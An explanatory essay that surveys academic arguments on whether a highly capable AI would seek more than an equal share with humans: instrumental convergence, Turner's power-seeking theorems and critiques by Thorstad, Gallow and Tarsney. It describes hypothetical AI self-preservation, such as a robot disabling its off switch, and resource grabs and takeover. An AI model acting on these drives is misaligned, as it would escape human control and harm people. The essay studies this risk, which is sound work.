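# Whether a highly capable AI would settle for equality with humans, and whether AI progress continues past human level

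## What the question asks

Suppose an AI system became as capable as people, and people offered it an equal place among them, with the same rights and a fair share of the world's wealth. Would it stop there? Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about versions of this question since the early 1950s. It matters most in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could do serious harm and how people might prevent it, because the answer affects whether humans and a very capable AI could live alongside each other on settled terms.

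The question has two parts. The first is whether the AI would want more than an equal share, which depends on its goals. The second is whether AI that matches people in capability would still only match them a few years later. That depends on the technology and may have little to do with what the AI wants. Both parts rely on the word "equal", which has several meanings.

### Three meanings of equality

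The plainest meaning is equal capability, where the AI performs a stated task as well as a human does. "Human level" means little unless one specifies the task and the human, because the average person, a working professional and the best expert in the world differ widely in ability at chess, surgery and most other things. AI also reaches these levels at different times for different tasks, so a system that matches professionals at one task may be well ahead of them or well behind them at another. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems already far exceed people at various games and at predicting the structure of proteins.

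Equality can also mean an equal share of resources such as money, computing power and energy. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives humans a share x of one unit of resources and the AI 1 − x, so equal shares means x = 1/2. This treats humanity and AI as two blocs. If equality instead means the same amount for each individual, the split depends on how many copies of the AI are running, and copying software is cheap, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence*. If there were 8 billion people and 72 billion running copies of an AI, equal shares per individual would give the AIs nine tenths of the resources. Anyone who offers an AI "an equal share" therefore has to say whether they mean per bloc or per individual.

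Equality could also mean equal legal and political standing, where the law lets the AI own property, sign contracts, go to court and vote on the same terms as a person. Parties with equal legal standing can still be very unequal in power. Bales describes one party as having power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do things it otherwise would not do. By that definition, an AI that had one vote but could shut down the banking system would have power over other voters even if it never used that ability.

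An AI can easily be equal to humans in one of these senses but not in the others. For example, an AI system might draft commercial contracts as well as the average practising lawyer, which would make it equal in capability on that task. But it owns nothing, and the fee goes to the company that runs it. It also cannot sign the contract it drafted, and no court would hear it as a party.

### The ambition claim and the continuation claim

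Most of this literature uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of goals. Money is the usual example. An agent's ambition is how much power or how many resources it would seek, and what it would give up or risk to get them. The ambition claim is that a capable AI, offered an equal share of resources, would seek more.

The claim that a highly capable AI would not settle for equality with humans is about what the AI would pursue. It leaves open whether the AI would succeed, and what would happen to people if it did. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful parties often settle into cooperation or avoidance. It also argues that even an AI whose goals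 differ from ours is unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans. Someone can accept both arguments and still think the AI would seek more than equality.

The continuation claim is that AI capability keeps increasing past human level. Human level here has to mean the level of the best human experts, because passing the average person at a task would be very little evidence for the claim.

People have conflated the two claims from the start. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should therefore expect them at some stage "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). That inference depends on a premise about what the machines would want, which the quoted lines do not supply. The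 statistician I. J. Good was more careful in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that progress would continue past human level because a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he left open whether it would be ambitious.

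The modern argument that AI would be ambitious dates from *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took great care. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed this argument into two theses. The first concerns how intelligence relates to goals. The second, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources.

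Neither claim implies the other. The table gives a system for each combination.

| | The AI seeks more than an equal share | The AI does not seek more |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises past the best human experts** | A machine far beyond any human in practically every field, whose only aim is to calculate the decimals of pi, and which takes over ever more matter and energy to do it. This is Bostrom's example. | A system that designs drugs better than any living chemist, answers the request in front of it, and pursues nothing between requests. |
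| **Capability levels off at or below the best human experts** | Millions of copies of one system, each about as able as a good professional, which cooperate to gain control of money and institutions. | A bookkeeping system as good as the average professional bookkeeper, which closes the month's accounts and halts. |

For the lower left cell, Bales and colleagues list numbers as a route to power separate from superior ability. If enough capable copies of an AI cooperated, they might not need to outthink anybody. This may seem odd because people tend to picture a dangerous AI as a genius. For the upper right cell, the same review cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that it is both possible and desirable to build very advanced AI systems without goals of the relevant kind.

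AI progress could also continue past human level even if the AI has no ambition to surpass humans. Bales and colleagues observe that developers who reach human-level capability will have commercial and strategic reasons to go further. An AI could sincerely accept equality with humans and still become obsolete within a year if a company, hoping to win customers, trained a more capable successor that had not made the same agreement.

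The claims interact, however. Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise which means would serve its goals, so rising capability would strengthen any ambition an AI already had. It would also make the AI more likely to succeed in acting on that ambition. If both claims hold, the situation is much more worrying than if only one does.

### Agents, goals and expected utility

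An agent is a system that chooses its actions because they serve some goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on his paper, does not restrict how an agent is built, so a neural network and a theorem prover both qualify.

A robot that fetches coffee for an office will do as an example. Its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is coffee on the desk. Charging its battery and finding the lift are instrumental goals: it pursues them because they help with the coffee. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes. Say that hot coffee scores 10, lukewarm coffee 7 and no coffee 0. The café downstairs makes hot coffee but opens only six days in ten. The café across the park is always open, but the coffee goes lukewarm on the way back. To find the expected utility of a choice, one multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability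 and adds up the results:

- Downstairs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Across the park: 1 × 7 = 7

An expected-utility maximizer picks the option with the highest total, so this robot crosses the park.

If a passer-by in the park switches the robot off one time in ten, the trip's expected score drops to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and a robot that could disable its own off switch would recover the missing 0.7. An article in *Scientific American* uses a coffee robot to make the point that nobody has to build in a wish to survive, because a robot that has been shut down fetches no coffee. But if the designers score "lukewarm coffee, switch disabled" at 5 instead of 7, the robot leaves its switch alone, since 6.3 is higher than 5. Designers who think of the off switch can put it into the utility function, so the worry is about everything they do not think of.

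When writers on this subject say that an AI "wants" something, they need mean no more than that gap of 0.7.

Omohundro argues that a real AI would work like this because the alternative is wasteful. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel on every leg, and never end up better off by its own standards. A rival could charge it for each trip. An AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and Omohundro thinks it would eventually become an expected-utility maximizer.

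Bostrom gives this pressure less weight. He argues that an agent that never meets a clever exploiter, or that declines to bet, loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs, and that fixing them takes effort. His reply seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the utility function a useful idealisation that a given machine may fit well or badly. It is also unsettled whether a capable AI has to be an agent at all. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* calls this a matter of debate and "not at all obvious".

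### Whether intelligence settles the goals

Two opposite and equally common views assume that intelligence brings particular goals with it. One is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that grabbing more than its share is petty. The other is that a superior mind would never put up with equality.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. An AI's goals therefore can't be inferred from its intelligence alone.

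Much depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopts a similar definition by the computer scientist Shane Legg, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Neither definition specifies what the goals are. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for this kind of intelligence. As Bales and colleagues describe their argument, an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals, and an agent with that ability would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

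*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* also notes that philosophers still dispute whether intelligent creatures would converge on the same moral insights, and that an AI that reached those insights might not act on them. The narrow sense of intelligence is the relevant one for the question of equality, because taking a larger share of the world's resources requires planning but does not seem to require wisdom.

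The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. On this view, a superintelligence with modest goals is as possible as one with boundless goals, so the thesis doesn't directly support the ambition claim. Some people who use it think it proves more than it does. Bales and colleagues report a related complaint from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that the goals future systems actually have are what will matter, and that human intentions, training data and technical limits will constrain those goals.

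### Two readings of ambition

Human ambition usually comes with feelings, such as resentment at being treated as an inferior. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* traces this to competition for scarce resources, which gave social animals their dominance hierarchies and humans their contests over wealth and status. The paper argues that nothing comparable shapes AI, because people select AI systems for usefulness, and that reasoning like a human does not imply a human desire for power. Some of the writers most worried about AI partly agree. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) dismissed the idea of machines with "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status" as science fiction. They worried instead that AIs might have other uses for the resources people need to live.

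On this instrumental reading, an AI could be ambitious without pride or grievance. Bostrom compares this to filling in a tax return, which hardly anyone has a "drive" to do, but people do it because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* states that more resources or freedom of action could become useful to a system that places no final value on either, depending on its objective and the constraints around it. So even if the evolutionary argument is entirely correct, it rules out only resentment as a motive and leaves open the instrumental motive illustrated by the coffee robot.

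The human reading cannot be ruled out entirely. Bostrom allowed that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, and systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing can write as if they felt proud or wronged. Whether they also behave that way has to be tested, because philosophical argument will not settle it.

The two readings have different implications for an offer of equality. If an AI sought power because it resented its lower status, equal rights and an equal share would address the cause and might well stop it from seeking more. On the instrumental reading, an equal share is simply an amount of resources, and the AI would accept it or press for more depending on what else it could achieve with more. Bales sets out the case for thinking that such systems would be hard to satisfy, but he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because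 he doubts some steps of the argument and partly because he expects people to act on the risk.

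## Why more power serves most goals

Omohundro and Bostrom thought that almost any machine with a goal would share the coffee robot's reason for protecting its off switch, and would want several other things for the same reason. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would stop calculating if someone gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to keep its current one. Better reasoning would give it faster methods, better technology would give it faster processors, and more matter and energy would let it run more of them. Each of these reasons would still hold if the goal were to make paperclips or a malaria vaccine. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives Bostrom's list of convergent means as self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, technological advancement and resource acquisition. Omohundro's list was much the same.

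Neither of them used the word "power" much. Later writers did because it covers nearly everything on the list, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

Bostrom wrote that the pi calculator would often have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to remove possible threats, and people are both a possible threat and a supply of matter. If so, an equal share would not satisfy it. But the argument up to that point shows only that more resources would help, and the claim that it would have reason to acquire an unlimited amount needs a separate argument.

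### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject tend to conflate. Each is harder to defend than the one before.

The usefulness claim is that power would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. It needs only the observation that money, energy and continued existence help with most things. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, but few people would deny the usefulness claim on any ordinary understanding of that word.

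The pursuit claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents will therefore seek power. Bostrom infers this from power's usefulness, linking the two claims with the word "implying", but Gallow thinks the inference is bad. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first, since that would delay the delivery. So the pursuit claim also requires that having power would help the agent's goals more than getting it would set them back, and that the AI is the kind of system that has goals and optimises for them.

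Some people answer that a superintelligence could gain power with only small drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about its desires. That seems too hasty, because some drawbacks depend on ability as well as desire, such as the years it takes to become a billionaire and the likelihood of failure. A system that could earn the money in an afternoon would give up far less of whatever else it cared about.

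The third and strongest claim Thorstad considers, the catastrophe claim, is that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. He offers himself as a counterexample. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He occasionally compromises on these values, but he would not abandon them for a large sum. Establishing the catastrophe claim therefore requires showing that an AI would find power useful and also that it would care so little about everything else that it would find the ruin of humanity acceptable.

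The claim that more power serves most goals doesn't establish how much power an agent will seek. Suppose one AI can achieve 99.9 per cent of what it wants with an equal share of the world's resources, and another can achieve barely half. More power would help both, but they would respond very differently to an offer of equality. The difference is whether a limited amount of resources can satisfy the AI's goal, which the next section discusses.

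The ambition claim is stronger than the pursuit claim but weaker than the catastrophe claim. A person who would never rob a bank may still ask for a pay rise every year, and an AI could similarly seek 60 per cent of the world's resources through lawful trade. So even if Thorstad's argument against the catastrophe claim succeeds, it does not show that an AI would settle for equality.

One common defence of the catastrophe claim is that developers are bad at giving AI systems the goals they intend. Thorstad agrees that they will make mistakes, but he thinks the size of the mistake matters. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning its goals would differ from the ones people want it to have, but it would not endanger anyone. A system would disempower people only if it gave far too little weight to the harm of doing so, or valued some other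 goal so highly that the achievable gains outweighed that harm.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best available. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models, unlike Russell's machine, understand what people mean by such requests. It is weak evidence about how they would act, because a system can describe the right action in conversation and do something else when it has a task to finish.

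### A theorem about keeping options open

The informal argument doesn't persuade everyone, so several researchers have tried to prove a version of it. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, and the closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward.

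Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect starting from state s, given reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is in, which it can no longer influence. E averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

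For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there for good and receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4, and with ten it is 10/11. More options mean more power, but the gains shrink quickly, from 1/6 for the second option to 1/110 for the tenth. Rewards without an upper limit would make the gains shrink more slowly, but in this example an agent that had to give up much reward to get its tenth option would do without it.

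In the theorem, Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by comparing shuffled versions of the same reward function. Each version assigns the same numbers to different states, and the full set of versions is called an orbit. They count how many members of the orbit favour each action. They show that if one action leads to a set of possibilities that contains a relabelled copy of what another action leads to, at least as many members favour the action with more possibilities as favour the other.

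Suppose a patient robot can end up in one of four places, shutdown or one of three rooms, and can stay in any of them indefinitely. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned, one to each place, in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the robot does best by avoiding shutdown. More generally, if there are n places besides shutdown and the rewards for all n + 1 are drawn in the same way, without ties, each place is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is then best in 1/(n + 1) of cases, and the robot avoids it in the other n/(n + 1).

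The original theorem guaranteed only "at least half". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this to at least three quarters for an environment with three alternatives to shutdown, which matches the formula. The paper suggests that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

The benefit of having more options depends on how patient an agent is. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 considers only the next state, so the number of states reachable from there doesn't matter to it. A patient agent can pass through the next state and choose among the states beyond it.

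The same counting applies to any single resting place, such as a particular spot on the floor, since most reward functions do not favour a robot staying there forever either. Shutdown differs because an agent cannot leave it, so an agent that prefers to end up anywhere else must never enter it. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason for an agent to stay switched on, but much less reason to take over everything else.

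Seeking power is not always optimal in the model. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one road leads to a hub with access to three destinations and another leads more directly to two of them. The hub gives the agent more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3 on the direct road. But two times in three the best destination is one of the two on the direct road, and the agent does better to take that road.

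### Objections to the theorem, and replies

Turner and colleagues go further than their proofs when they discuss real AI. They conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad has three objections to using the theorem to support the catastrophe claim.

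Thorstad first objects that the argument shifts its premise. The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which would matter a great deal if an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, because people could not turn it off. But the theorem doesn't show that an AI would try. He adds that the agents in the model seek power only in the sense of being well placed to achieve their goals, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales can seek that kind of power too.

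The best reply is that the off switch is a large part of the balance of power. If people can turn an AI off whenever they like, they can get it to do many things it otherwise would not. An AI that stops them from turning it off takes that power away from them, even if it takes nothing else. It may also have a reason to weaken anyone who could still switch it off. Whether it would act on that reason depends on whether weakening people is easier and safer than reassuring them. The theorem does not settle this, because its environments contain no other agents with plans of their own. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking policies disempower others. The reply therefore shows that the theorem is relevant to control over AI, but Thorstad is right that the step to disempowerment is missing.

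Thorstad's Dreamland example is more damaging. It replaces the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, in each of which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. Because Dreamland contains far more possibilities than the rest of the environment, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If that is right, we could solve the danger simply by telling AI systems about Dreamland. One could object that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, but this objection abandons the state-counting that the original result depended on.

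With one shutdown state and three rooms, shutdown is the best outcome under a quarter of reward functions. With 997 dream states and three rooms, Dreamland is best under 99.7 per cent of them. But if the dream states are so alike that they always carry the same reward, Dreamland counts as one state and the figure falls to a quarter.

This suggests the reply that counting is reasonable as long as it includes only differences that might plausibly matter to the agent's goals. Most goals that people would give an AI concern things such as patients, profits or proofs, which counting sheep doesn't affect. But this reply requires knowing something about the goals before starting to count, and the theorem was appealing because it didn't require that knowledge.

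Whether most goals favour accepting an offer of equality depends on how the modeller represents the offer, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one representation over another. If "accept an equal share" is one state among a thousand, turning it down will be better for almost every reward function. If the modeller instead counts all the different things an AI could do with half of the world's resources as separate states, accepting may be better for a large majority of them.

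Finally, Thorstad objects that permuting an agent's goals reveals little about its behaviour, because the agent acts on the goals it has and doesn't consider the permuted ones. In his example, he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

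The best reply draws on Turner and Tadepalli's paper. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings, such as which outcomes earn a reward, readily redirects it from one outcome to another. They find that this property is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies, and that many procedures have it, including some that learn from experience and are far from optimal. Developers retarget AI systems all the time. If a slight change in training could easily have produced a different goal, then the other goals it could have produced are relevant to the risk. Thorstad's upbringing pushed him firmly in one direction, and it is fair to ask whether AI training does the same.

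Even so, the objection largely stands. The retargetability argument still relies on counting settings, and developers do not choose settings at random. Turner and colleagues conceded in the original paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that it may be hard to find one that does not reward bad forms of power-seeking. The count is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows nothing about how an AI was trained, but evidence about the training should change that guess, possibly by a lot.

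Turner has become more doubtful about the setting in which he proved the theorem, though his doubts don't affect the proofs. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from a transformative AI. He has since said that focusing on optimal policies is misleading for thinking about alignment, and he thinks his paper with Tadepalli explains the concern better. In a footnote to an updated version of the original paper, he and his colleagues say they assume that a reward function reasonably describes a trained agent's goals. They add that this is only sometimes roughly true, for instance in chess.

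### Which means are convergent

Gallow tests the pursuit claim by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia. He draws her desires at random, and they assign a number to each "world", meaning a complete way that things might turn out. He expects no world to satisfy her better than any other, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help him predict how much she likes the others. He then gives her a decision and calculates how likely she is to make each choice.

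If Sia has a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. She is as likely to prefer leaving humanity's resources alone as taking them. With three or more acts, some biases appear. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how her desires are drawn, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance. This bias can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of her preferring each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The bias also has no obvious connection with power, because a new technology or an enhanced mind may make the future less predictable.

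Sia also tends to favour choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one per day, and can take only one. If she turns down the first nine, she has to take the last. She takes the first prize only if she wants it more than all nine of the others, so she waits nine times in ten, by the same arithmetic as in the shutdown example.

However, a preference for further choices differs from a preference for survival or power. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Sia leans towards the roulette because only it can lead to further decisions. A world without people might also offer her fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on those around them.

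Goal preservation is the best-supported item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her choose the first. There are three possible outcomes, two of which require keeping her desires. If each is equally likely to be the one she prefers most, she keeps her desires two times in three. Even this result is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

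Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis has some truth to it but is mostly false. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

Turner and Gallow reach such different results partly because they disagree about what an agent can care about. In Turner's model, rewards attach to states, so a patient agent doesn't care how it reached them. In Gallow's, a cure for cancer obtained by theft and the same cure obtained by trade are different worlds, and how much Sia wants one is independent of how much she wants the other. That independence is hard to believe of any real agent. An agent that wanted a cure would presumably want it either way, and would then favour whichever route was more likely to work. A trained AI is unlikely to fit either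 model well, because Turner's excludes preferences about means and Gallow's assigns them at random.

### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defends a more qualified version of the thesis. He also assumes an expected-utility maximizer with unknown goals, but he asks which positions such an agent would prefer. Each position lets the agent bring about certain lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every lottery the other does and at least one more.

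On this definition, Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Being alive counts as more powerful than being dead, or nearly does, because a living agent can always do nothing and get roughly the same result. Having free information also counts as more powerful than lacking it, because the agent can ignore it. If one position improves on another in every direction, as extra money might if it helped with any aim, an agent with any preferences at all will almost certainly choose it and accept at least a small risk to get it.

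Real choices are rarely so clear, because each option usually lacks something that another offers. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. His proof uses two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

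| | Rule out one outcome | Triple the weight of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to please:** content with nine outcomes, dislikes one | 1 | 11/12 |
| **Hard to please:** wants one outcome, indifferent among the other nine | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one thing it dislikes, while an agent that only one outcome would satisfy wants the ability to bring that outcome about. Neither position is simply more powerful, so predicting which one an agent would choose requires knowing which kind of agent it is. The same is true of an AI choosing between an equal share with firm guarantees and a larger but insecure share. We can't predict its choice from the thesis that power is convergent, meaning useful for most goals.

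The exception is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than that, because it could bring about whatever outcome it most prefers. Literally absolute power is unattainable, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. When something close to absolute power is among the options, the difficulty of ranking them mostly disappears. If future AI systems instead face a world like that of humans today, where even the most powerful individuals come nowhere near absolute power and seeking it is dangerous, then the convergence of power may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

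This result matters for very capable systems because capability determines which options are within reach. An AI working alone with the ability of an average professional faces the same trade-offs as that professional. It might take a larger share of something and lose time, allies or safety as a result, and the theory gives little basis for predicting whether it will. An AI far beyond the best human experts at planning, persuasion and engineering might have an option that is better than equality for nearly any goal. Without any change in its desires, it could sincerely accept an equal share while that was its best option, then prefer something else once its abilities had grown. The claim that a highly capable AI would not settle for equality therefore depends in part on the claim that AI progress continues past human level.

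This argument also has limits. Nearly every agent would rank near-absolute power first, but that ranking doesn't show how much better it is than the second-best option. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has serious downsides. If an equal share already gives an AI 99 per cent of what it could ever get, the most it can gain is the last one per cent, and a modest risk of losing everything would outweigh that. A later section gives those odds.

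One party can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Power becomes at least partly a contest when the parties want different things and will not give way, and an agreement on equal shares is presumably meant to manage that situation.

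### Preferences about one's own conduct

Nearly all of these arguments assume that an agent judges an action by its results. Thorstad's refusal to rob the bank could fit that assumption, if he refuses because the robbery would harm the bank's customers. But he might be unwilling to be a robber even when the robbery would do more good than harm. An AI could have preferences of this kind, and so could Gallow's Sia. She might be able to take over the world's computers to calculate pi, but prefer not to interrupt the calculation she is doing.

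Tarsney accepts that such preferences would undermine the strongest form of convergence, because nobody can be certain that an agent will take a useful action if its aversion to that action may be arbitrarily strong. He suspects that the weaker forms still hold. To someone who knows nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. These possibilities cancel out, so the usefulness of power still makes the agent more likely to seek it.

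That reasoning is sound for an agent we know nothing about, but AI developers have every reason to train for the aversion and none to train for the attraction. A later section discusses how well they succeed in actual systems.

The strength of the AI's aversion to seizing control also matters. Suppose an AI values an equal settlement at 8 and full control at 10, but subtracts a penalty of 3 for seizing control. Seizing control is then worth 7, so the AI keeps to the settlement. If a new technology makes everything ten times as valuable but the penalty stays at 3, the settlement is worth 80 and seizing control is worth 100 − 3 = 97, so the same AI takes over. A fixed penalty therefore protects people only while the stakes are small. To protect them at any stakes, the penalty would have to grow with the stakes, or the AI would have to rule out seizing control altogether.

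An absolute rule against seizing power needs a definition of seizing. Disabling an off switch or breaking into a bank's computers clearly counts, but outbidding every human competitor for land and electricity year after year probably does not. Accepting power that people freely hand over probably doesn't count either. An AI firmly averse to taking things by force or fraud might never attempt a coup and still end up with nine tenths of the world's resources through ordinary trade.

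## Goals that can be satisfied and goals that cannot

How much an AI would gain from a larger share of the world's resources depends on how much of what it wants those resources would produce, and on how much it values each additional unit. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems that people could more easily strike deals with, gives the simple example of an AI that cares only about paperclips and values the billionth as much as the first. Each unit of resources always makes one paperclip, and the AI knows this and acts on it. It therefore values every unit of resources equally, however many it already has.

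If either assumption changes, additional resources become worth less and less to the AI. It might value the billionth paperclip less than the first, or it might run out of easily mined iron, so that each new paperclip takes more resources to make than the last. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that something like the iron shortage affects most agents, because an agent uses up its best opportunities first.

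### Four shapes

If we treat humanity and AI as two blocs and set total resources to 1, an equal share is 1/2. The AI's utility is a function of its share, w, and that function can take several shapes.

An AI with linear utility values each unit of what it wants equally. If its utility always rises but is bounded, each unit adds a little less than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling without reaching it. For other goals, units above some threshold add nothing. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, gives the example of an AI that values copies of a particular genome, but only up to some number. A positional goal depends on outranking others.

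To compare how much each AI would give up for a larger share, suppose it has a century to pursue its goal, and its share determines how well it does each year. It can get everything, but only if it first stops pursuing its goal for a while. The last column gives the longest pause it would accept.

| Shape | Utility of share w | With half | With everything | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | w | 0.5 | 1 | 50 years |
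| **Bounded but always rising** | 1 − exp(−20w) | 0.999955 | 0.999999998 | Under two days |
| **Flat above a threshold** | 10w up to a tenth of everything, then 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| **Positional** | 1 if w is more than half, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | Almost the whole century |

Moving from half to everything doubles the linear AI's utility but adds only about 0.000045 to the bounded AI's. Both would take the other half if it required no sacrifice, but the linear AI would give up fifty years of work for it, while the bounded AI would not give up even a few days. Knowing that an AI would want more is therefore little help in predicting how hard it would be to live with.

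An AI whose satisfaction curve has a ceiling won't necessarily be content with half of all resources, because the result depends largely on the number 20 in the formula. If satisfaction is 1 − exp(−kw), where w is the AI's share of resources, having everything is worth 1 + exp(−k/2) times as much as having half. With k = 20, that is barely more than 1. With k = 1 it is 1.61, and as k approaches zero it approaches 2, which is the linear case. If satisfaction instead stops rising at a threshold, the level of the threshold matters in the same way. An AI that needed four fifths of all resources would be only 62.5 per cent satisfied with half, and would pause for up to 37.5 years to get the rest.

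Equality can never satisfy the positional AI, because it wants more than humans have. Making everyone richer doesn't help either. If the world's wealth doubled, a linear AI with half of it would be as well off as if it had taken everything before the doubling, but a positional AI with half would still have nothing it wanted. The positional AI is easier to live with in one respect, since 51 per cent would satisfy it completely and people could keep the other 49. It would want everything only if it cared about the size of its lead.

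Whether an AI that wants to be first would accept equality with humans also depends on what it wants to be first in. An AI that wanted only to be the best chess player could accept equal resources and equal legal standing. If AI lacks the drives that evolution gave social animals, it may rarely want to outrank others for its own sake. But developers train some systems by having them compete, which rewards winning.

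### One insatiable part

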